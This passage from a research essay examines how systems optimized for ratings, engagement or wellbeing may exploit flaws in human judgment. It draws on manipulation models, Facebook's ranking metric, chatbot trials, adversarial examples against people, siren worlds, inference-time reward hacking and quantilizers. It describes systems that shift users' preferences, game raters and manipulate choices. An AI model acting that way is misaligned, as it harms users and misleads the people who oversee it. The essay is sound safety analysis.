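Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students about a stranger who had already spent half his life in an experience machine. Of those who read this version, 55% thought the machine was the better choice for him, up from 16%. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) separates the causes of this rise using intermediate versions of the scenario. Removing distractions in Nozick's wording accounted for about 16 percentage points, and choosing for a stranger accounted for another 12. The last 12 came from giving the stranger equal time in and out of the machine, so status quo bias explains less than a third of the rise.

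Even that part may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who leave a familiar life lose particular friends and places, and that it is rational to want to keep them. Weijers later tested a related idea on American adults recruited online. When asked about entering a machine alone, 42% of 140 people said they should accept. When all of their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% of 101 people said so. Some of the apparent attachment to reality was therefore attachment to people. The reversed question also changes the choice itself, because someone who has always lived in the machine has different things to lose.

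Newer versions of the thought experiment compare two complete lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one inside a machine, so nobody has to leave one life for another. More than 90% of participants in one experiment favored the real life, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they could not choose the hedonist's answer, that the lives were equally good. Weijers concludes that the least biased scenario does not give strong evidence for or against hedonism. A developer who uses the intuition to rule out induced contentment is therefore relying on a judgment that shifts by 40 points with the details of the story. That unreliability doesn't justify plugging people in, though, because it leaves the question open.

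Asking the people inside wouldn't settle the question either. If most people would refuse to enter, but most would refuse to leave once inside, a system that moved them in could truthfully report that most of them were glad to be there.

### When the system can change the target

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically, using a system whose actions can change the person who evaluates them. In their simplest example, the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone in each round. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and values a round of them at −100, but one round turns him into a believer, who values each further round at +100. If the system leaves him alone for a round, he changes back. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that both versions of Bob value being left alone at 0 and that the system acts for ten rounds.

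| Whose verdict counts | Value of conspiracy theories in every round | Value of leaving Bob alone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is in each round | +800 | 0 | Show them every time |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 | Show them every time |

The second row adds one round at −100 to nine at +100. The measurements are correct and Bob is sincere throughout, but the best policy depends entirely on which of his judgments the developer uses.

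Developers often make this choice without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained to collect clicks over time resembles the second row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to the third row, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

The first row looks safest only because Bob started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started out believing them, his initial verdict would favor showing them forever, and the system would do best by drawing him back in if he began to have doubts. Following only a person's initial preferences can also make him miserable later. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition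 would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The fact that the system produced the believer's verdict isn't enough reason by itself to discount it. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise and comes to love it after a trainer gets him started, and many of us would trust his later verdict. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, where the influence can look welcome if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. So someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, and this is partly a moral judgment that the mathematics can't settle.

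They compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. This would stop the system from showing Bob even one round of conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out the trainer. The other objectives either permit influence that seems wrong in some cases or restrict the system so much that it is hardly useful.

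Changing how far ahead the system plans also has mixed effects. If it plans only one round ahead, it has no reason to convert Bob, since the first round brings a loss of 100 and the gains come later. But the same system will serve clickbait, which brings an immediate gain and loses the user's trust later. A wellbeing target usually means planning months or years ahead, which would discourage clickbait but also give the system time to benefit from changing what people want.

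### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

These problems would remain even if the developer could measure pleasure or satisfaction perfectly. In practice, the developer has to choose something it can record, which may have little to do with wellbeing.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about online can be good for our wellbeing, while passively reading and watching may not be. The change reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 5%, according to a later report in Fortune (2018). Facebook also foresaw some ways people might game the new ranking. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the feed would favor friends,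 family and posts that start conversations, but would continue to demote posts that goad people into commenting.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation for The Wall Street Journal, used internal documents to describe how the company measured success by scoring meaningful interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. In the fall of 2018, the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best, and cited BuzzFeed's own list of things that white people supposedly say. The post had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed for publishing it or quarrels between readers about race. Under Facebook's measure, even a comment calling the post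 shameful was a meaningful interaction. If all of those comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. This is adversarial Goodhart, since the parties had their own goals and learned what the measure rewarded. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. More encouragingly, one memo found that people considered posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

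The documents also reveal a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and the company worried that people would eventually leave. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments. In April 2020, staff proposed reducing the harm the ranking caused by removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health information. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if it significantly reduced the count of meaningful interactions, the metric Facebook had introduced in the name of wellbeing.

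Facebook disputed the newspaper's account. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, wrote that the newspaper's whole series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to the company's leaders. Internal documents listed by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, partly support Backstrom. They include plans to remove bullying and engagement bait from the measure, and a test of reducing the influence of angry reactions.

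The evidence of harm has limits too. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and political parties may prefer to blame it for their own choices. The reporting also doesn't establish whether users' lives became better or worse. The case does show how easily a company can announce one target and optimize another. The research Zuckerberg cited was about connecting with people we care about, but the comments and reshares Facebook optimized for also include quarrels with strangers.

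### Wanting more without being better off

Randomized trials of chatbots measure wellbeing more directly, with standard questionnaires about mood, anxiety and loneliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The chatbot was cold and formal at one extreme, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the relationship.

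The researchers tested whether liking and wanting would separate, as they can in gambling, where people may keep playing a game they enjoy less and less. At the first session, people found the friendly versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, however, people using the friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points), and this difference grew. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points.

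They were no better off for it. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between users of the friendly and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, was also too small to distinguish from zero. People felt slightly happier right after talking to a friendly version, but this benefit faded over the month.

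Only about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, while 45% increased on both. Kirk and colleagues estimate that friendly versions produced one extra case of the first pattern for every 23 people. "Wanting" here mostly means reported sadness at the end of a conversation, which is far weaker than compulsion. This sadness rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye at the end of the study, and 44% did, but on average those with friendly versions were no more likely to do so than those with cold ones.

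A smaller trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), gives another reason for caution. In it, 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. But that study followed people who had chosen to use a companion, and those already withdrawing from others may have used it most.

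A single conversation can also influence people without helping them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The first group's wellbeing was slightly lower than the hobby group's right after the conversation and no different at the follow-up.

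The same experiment shows how a survey about benefit can mislead. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had ignored it. The difference was the same for tips about hobbies, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who follow advice may already be more willing to change their lives, or may report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

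Neither of the British trials randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so they don't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing. They also measured feelings and health, not moral judgment. They do support part of the worry, that what people like at first is a poor guide to what benefits them. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in single conversations, when a friendly chatbot has its greatest advantage.

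### What a better target would fix

A developer who judged the versions in that trial by users' wellbeing over a month, instead of their first impressions, would have had no reason to choose the friendly ones. The same target would count against flattery that eventually leads to someone losing a friend, whether or not they see the connection. Both are substantial improvements over ratings, whichever account of wellbeing is correct, because a lost friendship would count as a loss under accounts based on pleasure, desire or most lists of goods.

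But the friendly versions did no measurable harm either, so a wellbeing target would not have penalized them. If two chatbots tie on wellbeing, anything else in the reward will decide between them, including how many people renew their subscriptions. Detecting small differences also requires large studies. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, though adjusting for how people felt beforehand would reduce this number. Wellbeing takes weeks to measure, while a thumbs-up arrives within seconds, so developers will be tempted to use a quicker sign of wellbeing, as Facebook did with comments.

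Even a perfect measure of the man's wellbeing would leave out his sister's. If he would be happier never apologizing, a system that serves only his wellbeing should help him forget the quarrel, exploiting his moral error for his own good. A developer could add her wellbeing to the target, but would have to decide how much it counts against his, and whether making him less spiteful is a legitimate way to raise the total. These are also moral judgments, and the people making them have the usual biases. But they can at least write down their answers for others to criticize before the system starts optimizing, which can't be done with the judgments behind a thumbs-up.

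## Do human values have adversarial examples that a stronger optimizer would find?

Writing down a moral judgment before a system optimizes for it lets other people object, but only if they can see what is wrong with it. The flattering reply to the man who kept his sister waiting is an easy case, because most strangers would notice the flattery. Wei Dai worries about cases that careful people would also get wrong, and that nobody encounters until an optimizer searches for them.

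Ordinary experience can't rule out adversarial examples for human values. *ironing out the squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. It made no mistakes on ten million random points. But the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most directions, so points it would misclassify had to exist. People might likewise judge well in every situation they have faced and still misjudge others that a search could find. Finding out requires such a search, and researchers have done far more of this for vision than for morality.

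### Pictures altered to mislead people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pictures altered to fool image classifiers also mislead people. The researchers could not compute which pixels would mislead a brain, so they altered pictures to fool ten classifiers at once, after adding a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same alteration turned upside down. When neither label was right, as with an airplane altered so that classifiers would label it a dog, people chose the intended wrong label more than half the time.

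The researchers counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the original picture, reasoning that viewers with unlimited time would generally still give that label. They were therefore judging hurried people by the standard of unhurried people. Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wanted to fool people with no time limit would need a better standard than human labels. Moral judgment has this problem from the start. If an argument fools the man at midnight but not the next morning, his later judgment exposes it, but there is no such evidence when an argument fools everyone even with plenty of time to think.

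Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the extra errors in the hurried task at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then removed the time limit, showed participants two slightly different versions of one picture, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the picture showed an omelet. When no pixel changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255, people chose the version altered toward the named category 52% of the time, against 85.3% for a neural network. Over a range of alterations up to eight times as large, people were about 5 to 7 points above chance. But people made few errors when they classified a single altered picture. The alteration mattered when people had almost no other basis for choosing, much as wording seems to matter most in moral dilemmas where people are undecided.

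Networks trained to resist adversarial examples produced much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to alter pictures of animals. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of nine categories. About 90% of their answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, and equally large alterations designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

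It is less clear that these people were wrong. The alterations had a total size of 30, on a measure by which two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that at sizes above 20, someone could change people's answers simply by pasting a new object into the picture. If a picture of a dog has acquired enough of a bird's features, "bird" may be a fair answer. But Gaziv and colleagues showed that blending in a second photograph had no effect at the same size, so their search found something more efficient than blending.

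Other experiments cast doubt on how much people and ordinary networks share. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with fooled networks, and that this agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

### From neurons to verdicts

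Guo and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in a monkey's brain, recording from 21 sites in the part of the visual system that responds to objects. Over six days they repeatedly altered pictures using a computer model of those sites, measured the monkey's response, and retrained the model on the results. The sites were about ten times less sensitive to alterations than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks trained to resist attack. The sites' measured sensitivity is a minimum because the model was imperfect. A modest alteration could make sites fire about 310 times a second at pictures from their least preferred categories, compared with 216 for their most preferred. People asked to detect the smallest alterations were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

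The experiment measured neurons, and nobody showed that the monkey mistook one object for another. It therefore doesn't establish that moral concepts, which presumably also depend on neurons, are equally fragile, or that a search could find a scene that seems supremely fair to us and isn't. Guo and colleagues say that recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that some later stage may correct the errors. A considered moral verdict goes through many more stages than recognizing a dog, including memory and conversation with other people, and each stage can catch a mistake or perhaps introduce one.

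Finding adversarial examples for human values is also difficult because an optimizer usually has to search against a model of people, who are too slow to search against directly, and the model's mistakes may differ from ours. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of attack-resistant networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the networks' answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

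The design guaranteed that the four networks would average 50%, because when two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. The experiment tested whether any network would do clearly better than the rest, and none did. In a fairer comparison, 17 other networks that played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. *ironing out the squiggles* took the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that machines could learn to see as we do, but these newer figures are less encouraging. They also suggest that a strong search against a model of human judgment will often find errors that only the model makes, which people could catch if they looked.

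### Programs that learn to steer choices

People play too slowly for an adversary to be trained on them directly, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained one neural network to imitate how people play a game and a second, the adversary, to steer the first. They then tested the adversary on people in three games.

In the first, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and a choice sometimes earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 smiley faces to each square but could decide when. It assigned the favored square's rewards to turns when players were likely to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when they were unlikely to choose it. The 157 players chose the favored square 70% of the time. This is a large effect, but they weren't being foolish, because the favored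 square had paid them more often.

The second game required players to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The adversary rearranged the order of the shapes, which raised the average number of mistakes over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. These mistakes were slips of attention and had no moral content.

In the third game, which involved trust, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. A version trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second version, trained to equalize earnings, narrowed the gap between its earnings and the player's. Deciding whether to trust someone is close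 to a moral judgment, but the players only had to predict what their partner would do next. Nobody asked them whether their partner had treated them fairly, though many would probably have called it unfair after the last round.

The first game also shows that such exploits can be specific to their target. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered a model imitating human players only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that model. A system therefore needs data about its target, and a chatbot with millions of conversations has that data.

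Deng, Wang and colleagues applied a related method to moral dilemmas in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* They had 200 people answer yes or no to everyday dilemmas and trained a small language model to imitate each person. The models were crude, predicting an individual's answers 63.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for a model of the whole group. For pairs of participants, the researchers then picked dilemmas on which the two models disagreed. The participants themselves disagreed on 43% of these, compared with 37% of dilemmas picked using an untrained model. When they disagreed, they did so in the predicted direction 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the untrained model. The method therefore produced the intended split on about 33% of dilemmas, compared with 18% for the untrained model.

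Deng and colleagues describe this as manipulating people's perception and moral choices, but the study had no perceptual task and did not test whether anyone's answer to a given dilemma changed. The researchers changed which dilemmas people faced, and each participant may have answered every one as they would have anyway. A platform could still use this method in a feed, making two friends seem to disagree more than they do by choosing what they argue about. Of all these experiments, this one's subject matter is closest to considered moral judgment, but it did not try to alter anyone's judgment. None of the experiments produced an adversarial example for a person's considered moral views.

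### Would people notice?

With so little direct evidence, the dispute that followed Dai's 2018 posts was about what to expect. Dai had previously thought of human moral errors as like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested something worse, that people judge sensibly only within a small, poorly marked region and badly all around it. Almost any powerful search will leave such a region, whereas a search has to be thorough to find a rare error.

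Dai gives an example outside the region. Suppose a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Would it be wrong to shut the game down, and would saving it first help if you never meant to resume it? Would it matter if identical creatures were living in other copies of the game? Leaving the game on isn't a safe default, because if the creatures don't matter, running it wastes resources that could do some good.

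Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people's quick judgments would go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but was not convinced that explicit reasoning would. He argued that people have some sense of what they know, so they should be able to notice when something is wrong. Reasoning has also worked well in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on.

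Shah's second point is stronger for engineering than for ethics. Engineers who reason badly about a bridge will eventually see it fall, and this feedback is much of the reason we trust their methods in new settings. Nobody gets comparable feedback about the creatures in the game. The evidence on whether people notice their errors is also mixed. Extra time helps with altered pictures, but when Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers reflect, the order of the cases influenced them just as much.

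Dai replied that reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Intuition and reasoning check each other, and we feel confused when they conflict. But the check fails if both err in the same direction, as when someone badly wants to believe a conclusion, or if someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thought this check might often be enough against other people but was unlikely to hold against a stronger optimizer. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it had already failed.

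Examples such as Nazism and cults show that large numbers of people can come to support terrible things without a superhuman persuader. They are weaker evidence that a bad argument could convince careful people who were free to disagree, because the Nazis also used censorship and violence, and cults often cut members off from their families. Many outsiders recognized the errors at the time. If the worst failures depend on isolation, an AI system that talks to people privately for hours could be dangerous even if its arguments are ordinary.

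Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, accepted much of this. He agreed that some inputs lead people to behave badly by standards they would endorse, and thought that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he questioned what the comparison with machine learning added, since the details of the problem and the available solutions are so different. For example, developers can retrain a classifier on its mistakes because they have the correct labels, but there are no such labels for the creatures in the game. Christiano saw the remaining disagreement as mild and about which problems deserve the most effort.

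The comparison does add a testable prediction. Researchers could have language models of increasing strength argue for moral conclusions that participants initially reject, let participants read a rebuttal and talk it over with friends, and ask for their verdict a week later. If the stronger models won more lasting converts to whatever conclusion they argued for, including opposite conclusions, Dai would be right to expect the check to weaken. If rebuttals and a week's thought removed the advantage at every level of strength, that would support Shah.

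### The argument from siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment about choosing the best-looking future is meant to show why a stronger search is more dangerous.

1. People judge a possible future by inspecting part of it.
2. The features that make a future look good are not exactly the ones that make it good, and beyond some point improving its looks makes it worse.
3. Some possible futures therefore look better than any good future does.
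4. The search is wide enough to include some of these, and it picks whichever future looks best.
5. So the search picks a future that isn't good.

The second premise describes a trade-off. Suppose every future has 10 units of effort, divided between what inspectors see and what they don't, and its value is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives the best future, with a value of 25, but inspectors see only 5 units. If all 10 units go into what inspectors see, the future looks twice as good to them, but its value is 0.

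Futures designed to look good can be a problem even if they are rare, and Armstrong thinks they are much rarer than acceptable ones. If one future in a million is good and one in a billion only looks superb, a search of ten million futures will contain about ten good ones and have a 1% chance of containing a misleading one. A search of ten billion will contain about 10,000 good futures and ten misleading ones, and the optimizer will choose a misleading one because it looks best.

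The premise about trade-offs may fail, because sometimes the easiest way to look good is to be good. If inspectors test a bridge by driving trucks across it, for example, the easiest way to pass is to build a bridge that can carry trucks. More thorough inspections also leave less room for neglect.

A bigger limitation is that Armstrong's argument does not involve moral error. The inspectors can have perfect values and still choose badly, because the terrible part is hidden from them. To make it an argument about values, we have to suppose that they see everything and still approve, perhaps of a world where everyone is content because they have learned to want very little. The claim that some futures look better than any good one then depends on people misjudging what they see, and Dai and Shah disagree about whether they would. The siren worlds argument shows why strong search would be dangerous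 if human values had such errors, but it gives no independent reason to think they do.

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed the fourth premise, arguing that an intelligent agent need not search for whatever an evaluator would score highest. He compared a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The second child gets what he wants if he fools his mother, but fooling her doesn't help the first child work hard. The first child still relies on his own judgment to choose between plans, but he doesn't want plans that would fool it, and he has a reason to avoid them if he knows his judgment can fail. Similarly, a brother who cares about his sister doesn't look for the idea that would make him feel most certain he has made amends.

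This is a good reply to the assumption that any powerful agent must exploit its evaluator. It also answers a question Dai was asked in 2018 about why an AI that shared our values would corrupt them when we object to being corrupted. Dai replied, in part, that an AI might do so by accident because it may not know how to ask for guidance without influencing the person it asks.

The reply is less reassuring about the systems that developers build today. Best-of-n sampling picks the output that scores highest, regardless of the values of the model that wrote it. Training on ratings also reinforces outputs that fool the rater, so developers who want an agent like the first child may get one like the second, or one that sincerely shares the rater's mistakes. An agent with sincere but mistaken values can do harm without searching for exploits. Even a well-meaning agent that compares a billion plans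 by its own estimates will tend to choose one it has overrated, unless it discounts for this. Turner shows that the danger depends on how an agent chooses, but no one has yet shown that developers can reliably train an agent that doesn't look for exploits.

### Exploit or moral progress?

Even a well-meaning agent would sometimes reach moral conclusions that shock people. If an agent persuades most of its users of something they used to find absurd or repugnant, it may have either exploited a flaw in their judgment or corrected one.

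In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest against slavery. They appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated, whatever their color, and asked whether their readers would accept being slaves. The Quakers who received it declined to act, and Philadelphia's Quakers did not bar members from owning slaves until 1776. A system that blocked every moral argument that most people found unacceptable would have blocked this one.

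Eugenics also seemed like moral progress to many educated people in the early twentieth century. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, whom the state had labeled "feebleminded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover the operation. American states went on to sterilize more than 60,000 people.

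These cases are easy to tell apart once the outcome is known, so a useful test has to separate them with evidence that people could have gathered at the time. Consistency with accepted principles doesn't separate them, because the protesters and Holmes each extended a rule their readers already accepted.

Checking an argument's factual claims works better. The protest relied on little that anyone disputed, since everyone knew that slaves had not consented to slavery. The case for sterilizing Buck depended on the claim that she had inherited a mental defect and would pass it on, but her school record, which anyone could have looked up, was ordinary. But this test fails when a conclusion rests on no doubtful facts, as with the question of whether copies of the game's creatures matter separately.

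Another test is whether the people who would be harmed object once they understand the proposal. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong without hearing it from Quakers. Buck had a lawyer who barely defended her, and the state sterilized her against her will. But it is hard to decide whose objections count, because slaveholders also objected to losing what they regarded as property. Asking about harm to persons instead of loss of property settles this case only for someone who already sees slaves as persons, which was part of the dispute. Some of those affected, such as animals, also can't say whether they object.

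Being persuaded of a moral claim is weaker evidence for it if the same methods could have persuaded us of the opposite. Suppose that before hearing any argument, we think a surprising moral claim has a 1% chance of being right. If we would be convinced 50% of the time when such a claim is right and 1% of the time when it is wrong, being convinced should raise our estimate to about 34%. But if a powerful persuader could convince us 90% of the time whether or not the claim was right, being convinced should leave our estimate at 1%, even though it would feel the same to us.

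Researchers can measure directly whether a system can persuade people of either side of a moral question by having it argue for a conclusion to one randomly chosen group and against it to another. If it convinces both groups, that is evidence of the system's skill and almost no evidence about the conclusion. If it can convince people of only one side, however hard it tries, that is some evidence for that side. The evidence isn't decisive, because people may share a bias that makes one side easier to argue. For example, a defender of slavery in 1688 would have won most such contests before an audience of slaveholders. The system may also not try equally hard for both sides.

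Evolutionary debunking arguments would be a hard case for all these tests. Dale and Saad point out that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values. An AI system might use one to persuade people to stop favoring their own species, on the grounds that this preference is an accident of natural selection. Biologists could check part of the factual claim, and researchers could test whether the system can also persuade people to return to their original view. But no experiment can settle the philosophical question of whether an accidental origin discredits a value. A contributor to the discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* goes further, arguing that a change one ethical system counts as corruption will count as improvement in another. This is too pessimistic about eugenics, where much of the argument rested on a false claim about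 heredity, but it may be right when the two sides agree on all the facts.

Agreement between people who reached a conclusion separately would be better evidence than the number of people who hold it. Quakers, evangelicals, secular philosophers and enslaved people came to oppose slavery for different reasons. Eugenics also had supporters across the political spectrum and in many countries, but they relied on the same bad genetics. The contributor to that discussion also expects it to become harder to work out what people would have valued without AI, because human values and AI will influence each other so closely. If most people have talked a question through with the same few systems, their agreement will be no better evidence than the eugenicists' was. Anyone who wants a comparison should therefore record the views of people these systems have not influenced while such people are still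 easy to find.

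## What keeps a system from profiting from moral mistakes?

To keep a system from exploiting moral mistakes, a developer has to make at least one of the four claims behind the worry false. Searching less keeps the effect from growing. Better-informed raters make fewer predictable errors. A check can filter out error-triggering replies before anyone sees them, and a different training target can stop rewarding such replies. Researchers have tried all four approaches, mostly on tasks unrelated to morality. Records of what people believed before AI systems influenced them could later reveal that moral views had shifted, but they wouldn't prevent the exploitation.

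### Searching less

In the example where 1% of a chatbot's replies hit a blind spot, users got the best replies on average when the search covered about 20 candidates. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition, some limited amount of optimization for some objective does better than none, however little the designer tells the agent about what people want. They mention two common ways to limit optimization, stopping training early and penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point. Both methods also give up some of the good that a more capable system could do.

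The proof doesn't give the stopping point, but Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to find it for best-of-n sampling. The developer collects a sample of replies with both the reward model's scores and the true scores, then calculates the n at which true quality stops rising. They also tested a softer version of best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n candidates but favors those with higher scores. In one test, they altered the scores of the top 5% of replies so that a higher score meant a worse reply. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned softer version achieved about 10% more true reward than always picking the top scorer.

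Khalaf and colleagues argue that true quality has at most one turning point as the search grows, which would make the best n easy to find. Their claim can't hold for every pattern of error. If raters overrate all blind-spot replies by the same 4 points, as in an earlier example, quality rises, falls and then recovers.

A bigger obstacle is that the method needs true scores. In these experiments they came from a simulation or from another reward model, and for factual questions they could come from an answer key. But if all the raters share a moral error, the developer has no true scores to sample and can't tell when quality began to fall. Guessing a safe limit is risky because it can be low. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n results got worse beyond 16 candidates. The preference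 labels contained 25% noise, about as much disagreement as researchers find among real raters.

A developer can also keep searching but distrust some of the high scores. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers a reply's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, so an unfamiliar reply needs a higher initial score to be chosen. This is better suited to errors that come from a lack of data than to errors that raters share. A reward model trained on the ratings of thousands of people who like flattery will give flattering replies high scores with little uncertainty. The tests also used mathematics and reasoning problems, where uncertainty is a better sign of error than it is in moral judgment.

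### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a way to limit optimization that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as what people would ordinarily do. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%, and with q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution.

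A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never uses the bottom 90% of the distribution, so it picks each remaining action at most ten times as often as the trusted distribution does. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with zero meaning no harm. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, so the limit also covers moral harms that no one has thought to measure. Methods that need true scores can't offer this.

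We can apply this to the chatbot whose replies hit a blind spot 1% of the time by treating its unselected replies as the trusted distribution. The replies that hit the blind spot have a true value of −1 but score about 3 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones.

| Fraction kept (q) | Taylor's limit on harmful replies | Actual share of harmful replies | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | −0.01 |
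| 0.1 | 10% | 9.5% | 1.53 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 62.8% | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 99% | −0.95 |

At q = 0.1, the actual share is close to the limit because nearly all the blind-spot replies score in the top tenth. Users still do slightly better than with best-of-n at its peak, where the mean true value was about 1.4. At q = 0.01, the limit allows any share, and most of the chosen replies are harmful.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while a drift penalty limits only the average change. In the earlier example with very heavy-tailed errors, a model could stay close to its starting point on average and still produce certain extremely overrated replies about 900,000 times as often as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times as common.

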